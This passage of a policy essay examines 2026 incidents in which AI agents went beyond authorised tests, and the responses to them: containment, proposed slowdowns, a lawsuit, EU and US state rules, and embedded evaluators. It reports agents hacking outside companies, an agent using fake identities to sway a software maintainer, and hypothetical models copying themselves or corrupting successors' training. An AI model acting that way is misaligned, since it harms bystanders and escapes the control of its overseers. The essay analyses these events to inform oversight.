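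McKerchar warns companies that run such agents that "authorising a model to attack a target does not bound where it goes". He advises them to assume that an autonomous agent can reach the whole internet until their containment proves otherwise. On this view, it matters little whether the public can buy a model, because a company that runs it without proper isolation endangers strangers either way.

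This position fits Anthropic's break-ins very well, since working isolation would almost certainly have prevented them. It fits some of the other incidents less well. OpenAI's agents got out through a previously unknown flaw, which ordinary precautions may not stop. The AISI agent used fake identities to try to win over a software maintainer, and the maintainer's judgement protected the project.

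McKerchar sees value in a model's own restraint as an extra layer of defence. He found it encouraging that Anthropic's newest model stopped by itself, but he wrote this in July, before Anthropic's re-runs showed that the model usually carried on.

### Slowing development

Some people inside the AI companies think capabilities are advancing too fast for safeguards or containment to keep up. In June, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. OpenAI argued the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must set the rules. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub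 Pachocki, among the signatories.

By September Amodei wanted the slowdown itself, for two reasons he gives in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). AI has begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a group of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group, no better aligned than the first, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He presents this as his own judgement and does not derive the figures.

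His plan has three steps. Each company would let outside evaluators work inside it, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In its September assessment of its own incidents, Anthropic also cited the difficulty of building realistic alignment tests as a reason to support coordinated, verifiable pacing.

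Slowing the growth of capabilities has an advantage over withholding because it applies to models that are still inside a company. Developers would have more time to learn how one model behaves before running a stronger one.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow, and he objects to letting the industry regulate itself. This objection is serious because a limit on everyone's progress could preserve the leader's position. It shows that somebody other than Anthropic should set the pace, but not that a slower pace would be less safe. Amodei now asks for legislation, and in his November essay he wrote that no one should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution.

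Four nonprofit groups want to go much further. On 12 November they asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They argue in their complaint, quoted in Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), that no other industry may treat developing unsafe products as inevitable. In *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026), Public Citizen presents the case as a way to stop systems that spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

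The lawsuit is based on California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint treats several activities as unlawful business practices, including developing artificial general intelligence and letting AI systems improve themselves. When the article appeared, a day after the filing, no court had ruled and no defendant had responded.

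The plaintiffs' best evidence is that the companies' own leaders have described the danger. But an order against these five companies would not bind foreign developers such as Moonshot AI, whose open-weight model is only months behind. Amodei calls stopping development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

### Harm without an outside user

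Withholding a model would be enough by itself if four things were true:

- Only outside users could cause the model to do harm.
- Nobody beyond the approved group could get access to it.
- No other developer would soon offer an equally capable model.
- Defenders and developers would make good use of the time gained.

The 2026 incidents directly contradict the first of these. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Two of the four Claude models that broke into outside systems were also unreleased, one an early checkpoint and the other an internal research model. Mythos 5 took most of the unsanctioned actions at AISI. Only approved organisations could use it without its cyber safeguards, and AISI was a legitimate tester.

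Models on general release, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.6 Sol, caused harm in tests, as withheld models did. No outside customer had asked for any of these attacks, so tighter control over customers would not have prevented them.

The unreleased models were in one respect more dangerous to people outside the companies than the public ones, because the companies had applied their filters and live monitoring mainly to the products they sold. Their later checks suggest that these protections would have stopped several of the attacks. A developer can run the same protections internally, but it would then learn less about how well the model can hack.

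Outside testing has tended to come too late to catch this kind of harm. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) notes that until recently outsiders often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which originated much earlier in development. Apollo also argues that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally. A misaligned model might run copies of itself without authorisation, or corrupt the training of its successor. Both examples are hypothetical, but the attack on OpenAI's own research infrastructure in July makes them more plausible.

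A supporter of withholding could reply that it was never meant to cover this risk. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because it was concerned about what outsiders would do with it, so an accident inside the company would not show that the restriction had failed. The restriction may have served its actual purpose reasonably well, since Anthropic's threat reports contain no case of malicious hacking with a Mythos model.

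The reply is fair to Anthropic's decision in April, but it implies that withholding needs other controls too. It is much less convincing when a company withholds a model because of how the model behaves. GPT-6.1 Astra's reported trouble staying within authorised tasks is a danger wherever the model runs, so keeping it from customers protects outsiders only if the company also stops using it or contains it well.

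AISI draws a similar conclusion from its own incident. It wants people to understand and address such problems before a laboratory uses a more capable system internally or shares it with trusted partners, as well as before a public release.

### Keeping access closed

The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April showed that a restricted release can fail almost immediately. But there is little sign that the leak helped attackers.

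The more serious risk is theft of the weights, which would put the model beyond its developer's control. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to make its weights more secure and to improve the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports Amodei's statement that neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the delay. The delay does suggest that Anthropic wanted to improve its security before training a more capable model.

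Restriction also makes some risks harder to see. The organisations that get a model without its filters are the most likely to use it on real systems, and the approved group tends to grow. Each new partner has to contain the model as carefully as its developer does, which even specialist testers at Irregular and AISI did not always manage.

### Rival models

The third condition held for about two weeks if the comparison is with GPT-5.5, and about seven months if with open-weight models. Amodei's description of the industry suggests that a company acting alone can't do much better. He wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which is why he called a six-week delay very substantial, according to Lotz.

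Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the resulting problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would do better if all showed restraint, but each does better individually by not showing it. An AI company that holds back a model loses sales and perhaps its lead, while the public gains little if a competitor releases a similar one. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told his industry that to survive, it "must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios contrasts his call with the enormous amount of money now invested in AI.

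Agreements between companies could make the restraint last longer, but Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. The legal difficulty is presumably competition law, which limits what rivals may agree among themselves. To keep China from catching up in the meantime, he proposes blocking exports of chips and chip-making equipment, blocking remote use of data centres, protecting model weights and cracking down on distillation. He also welcomes a White House agreement with China on a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

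These measures might widen the gap for future models. They can't affect weights that are already public, such as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Withholding a similarly capable model now protects people much less than it did in April.

### Using the time gained

Software maintainers have only partly used the time that withholding a model gives them to fix flaws. Most of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them by May still had no known patch in November. Withholding a model for longer would give them more time, but not more people to write and check patches, and both would help.

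Developers can also use the time to learn how to make models behave better. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, because models were then too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them for dangerous behaviour would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk.

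The research since July gives him some support. Within about three months, Anthropic and AISI had shown that Mythos 5's stated beliefs did not explain its behaviour, and Anthropic had identified missing training environments as a probable contributor to that behaviour. Researchers could not have learned this from much weaker models.

A company can study a dangerous model only by running it, and the harm in these incidents came from tests of dangerous models. A company that withholds a model to study it more closely may run it internally for longer and on harder tasks. The extra time makes people outside the company safer only if the containment is good enough for that work.

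Anthropic has also adopted an experimental waiting period. Lotz reports that the company will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve future models. Amodei presents this as a first step towards a speed limit on self-improving AI.

A two-week wait is short compared with the time companies have taken to notice problems. Anthropic didn't find its January break-in until August, and OpenAI's first clear warnings came about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The wait will be useful if live monitoring and targeted tests reveal faults quickly, but much less useful if the faults emerge from a later search of old transcripts.

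### Rules that apply before release

A company can improve its vetting of partners and work with maintainers to speed up patches, but restrictions on customers do not govern how the company itself handles its unreleased models. A few laws have begun to regulate that.

The European Commission has gone furthest in using them. Its AI Office gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models under the EU AI Act in August, and by October it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face attack and the break-ins by Claude models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Office had judged the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology,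 said the questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor use of their models.

Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reports that the European Commission is still assessing the two companies' answers. Formal investigations could open as early as December and lead to fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Some rely on Article 2, which exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Read broadly, this exemption covers a security test on an unreleased model, even one that goes wrong. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts question how far the EU's powers extend when a model escapes from a test.

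There are two arguments on the other side. First, under the same article, the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the agents acted on real companies. Second, the Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce risks from development, as well as from sale and use.

Neither argument clearly settles the matter. The companies had not planned a real-world test, and the duty to manage development risks applies to firms as providers of models they have put on the market. Under a narrow reading, the Act might therefore cover GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, but not the research model that most of the agents ran on. The Commission's first case could decide whether European law treats an unreleased model as a risk to the public or as private research.

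Three American states have laws aimed at large developers of frontier models. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) describes the duties in New York and California, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the audit rule in Illinois.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days |
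| New York's RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Start of 2027, with audits from 2028 | Undergo an independent audit every year |

SB 53 does address models before release. A developer must explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risks from its internal use of a model, and must send summaries of its assessments to the state. But the law's definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic damage. The summer's break-ins caused none of these, so they probably did not trigger the 15-day reporting deadline.

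An outside audit could be more useful, because it does not depend on the company recognising an incident and judging it serious enough to report. The first such audits in Illinois will come at least 17 months after the attack on Hugging Face.

The duties in the table require companies to disclose, report and accept checks, but not to get permission before they train a model or use it internally. Amodei wants a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would let the government block either activity. Stanton reports that Amodei also wants a defined process for these decisions, so that they are not arbitrary or secret. Anthropic had complained of similar problems with the government's June order on Fable 5.

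Regulation would cover the gap that withholding a model leaves, but its prospects are uncertain even though Democrats take control of Congress in January. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies have begun to let outsiders examine their internal work by agreement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving METR staff access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. But it can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR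 Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

An early report shows how much that power can matter. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The report quotes Anthropic's explanation that it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it described the gaps in a table.

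The chair of a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic to explain the redactions. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Pip White (2026) replied for the company on 4 December that it could not give the committee the full report. She accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

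The rationale for the redactions is reasonable, since publishing methods that speed up AI research could make the race faster. But the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement, and a company could use the same rationale to hide something embarrassing. METR's right to say what is missing is therefore an important protection.

Anthropic also works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years. It concedes that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. A firm investing that much alongside Anthropic will find it harder to show its independence than a nonprofit that takes no money from Anthropic.

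OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" for evaluators in September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

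Apollo Research has the broadest remit of the groups whose terms are public. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that a team of six will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own alignment or the controls on them. The team will cover training, evaluation and OpenAI's internal use of its models, which testing before release misses. Apollo may also publicly explain the limits it worked under.

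Those limits include whom its staff may talk to. The assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who approaches them and is not on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. She values such conversations because employees can tell assessors what the assessors have missed. OpenAI staff had noticed the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response knew of it, so internal messages could well have contained the first warning.

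OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot in which Transluce staff have six weeks of access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' chains of thought. Transluce takes no payment. OpenAI approves which staff take part, decides on any requests for further access and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

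The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was one of these. If the assessors found similar behaviour in another internal-only model, they could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full report, but they could not publish the finding to warn companies at risk of attack.
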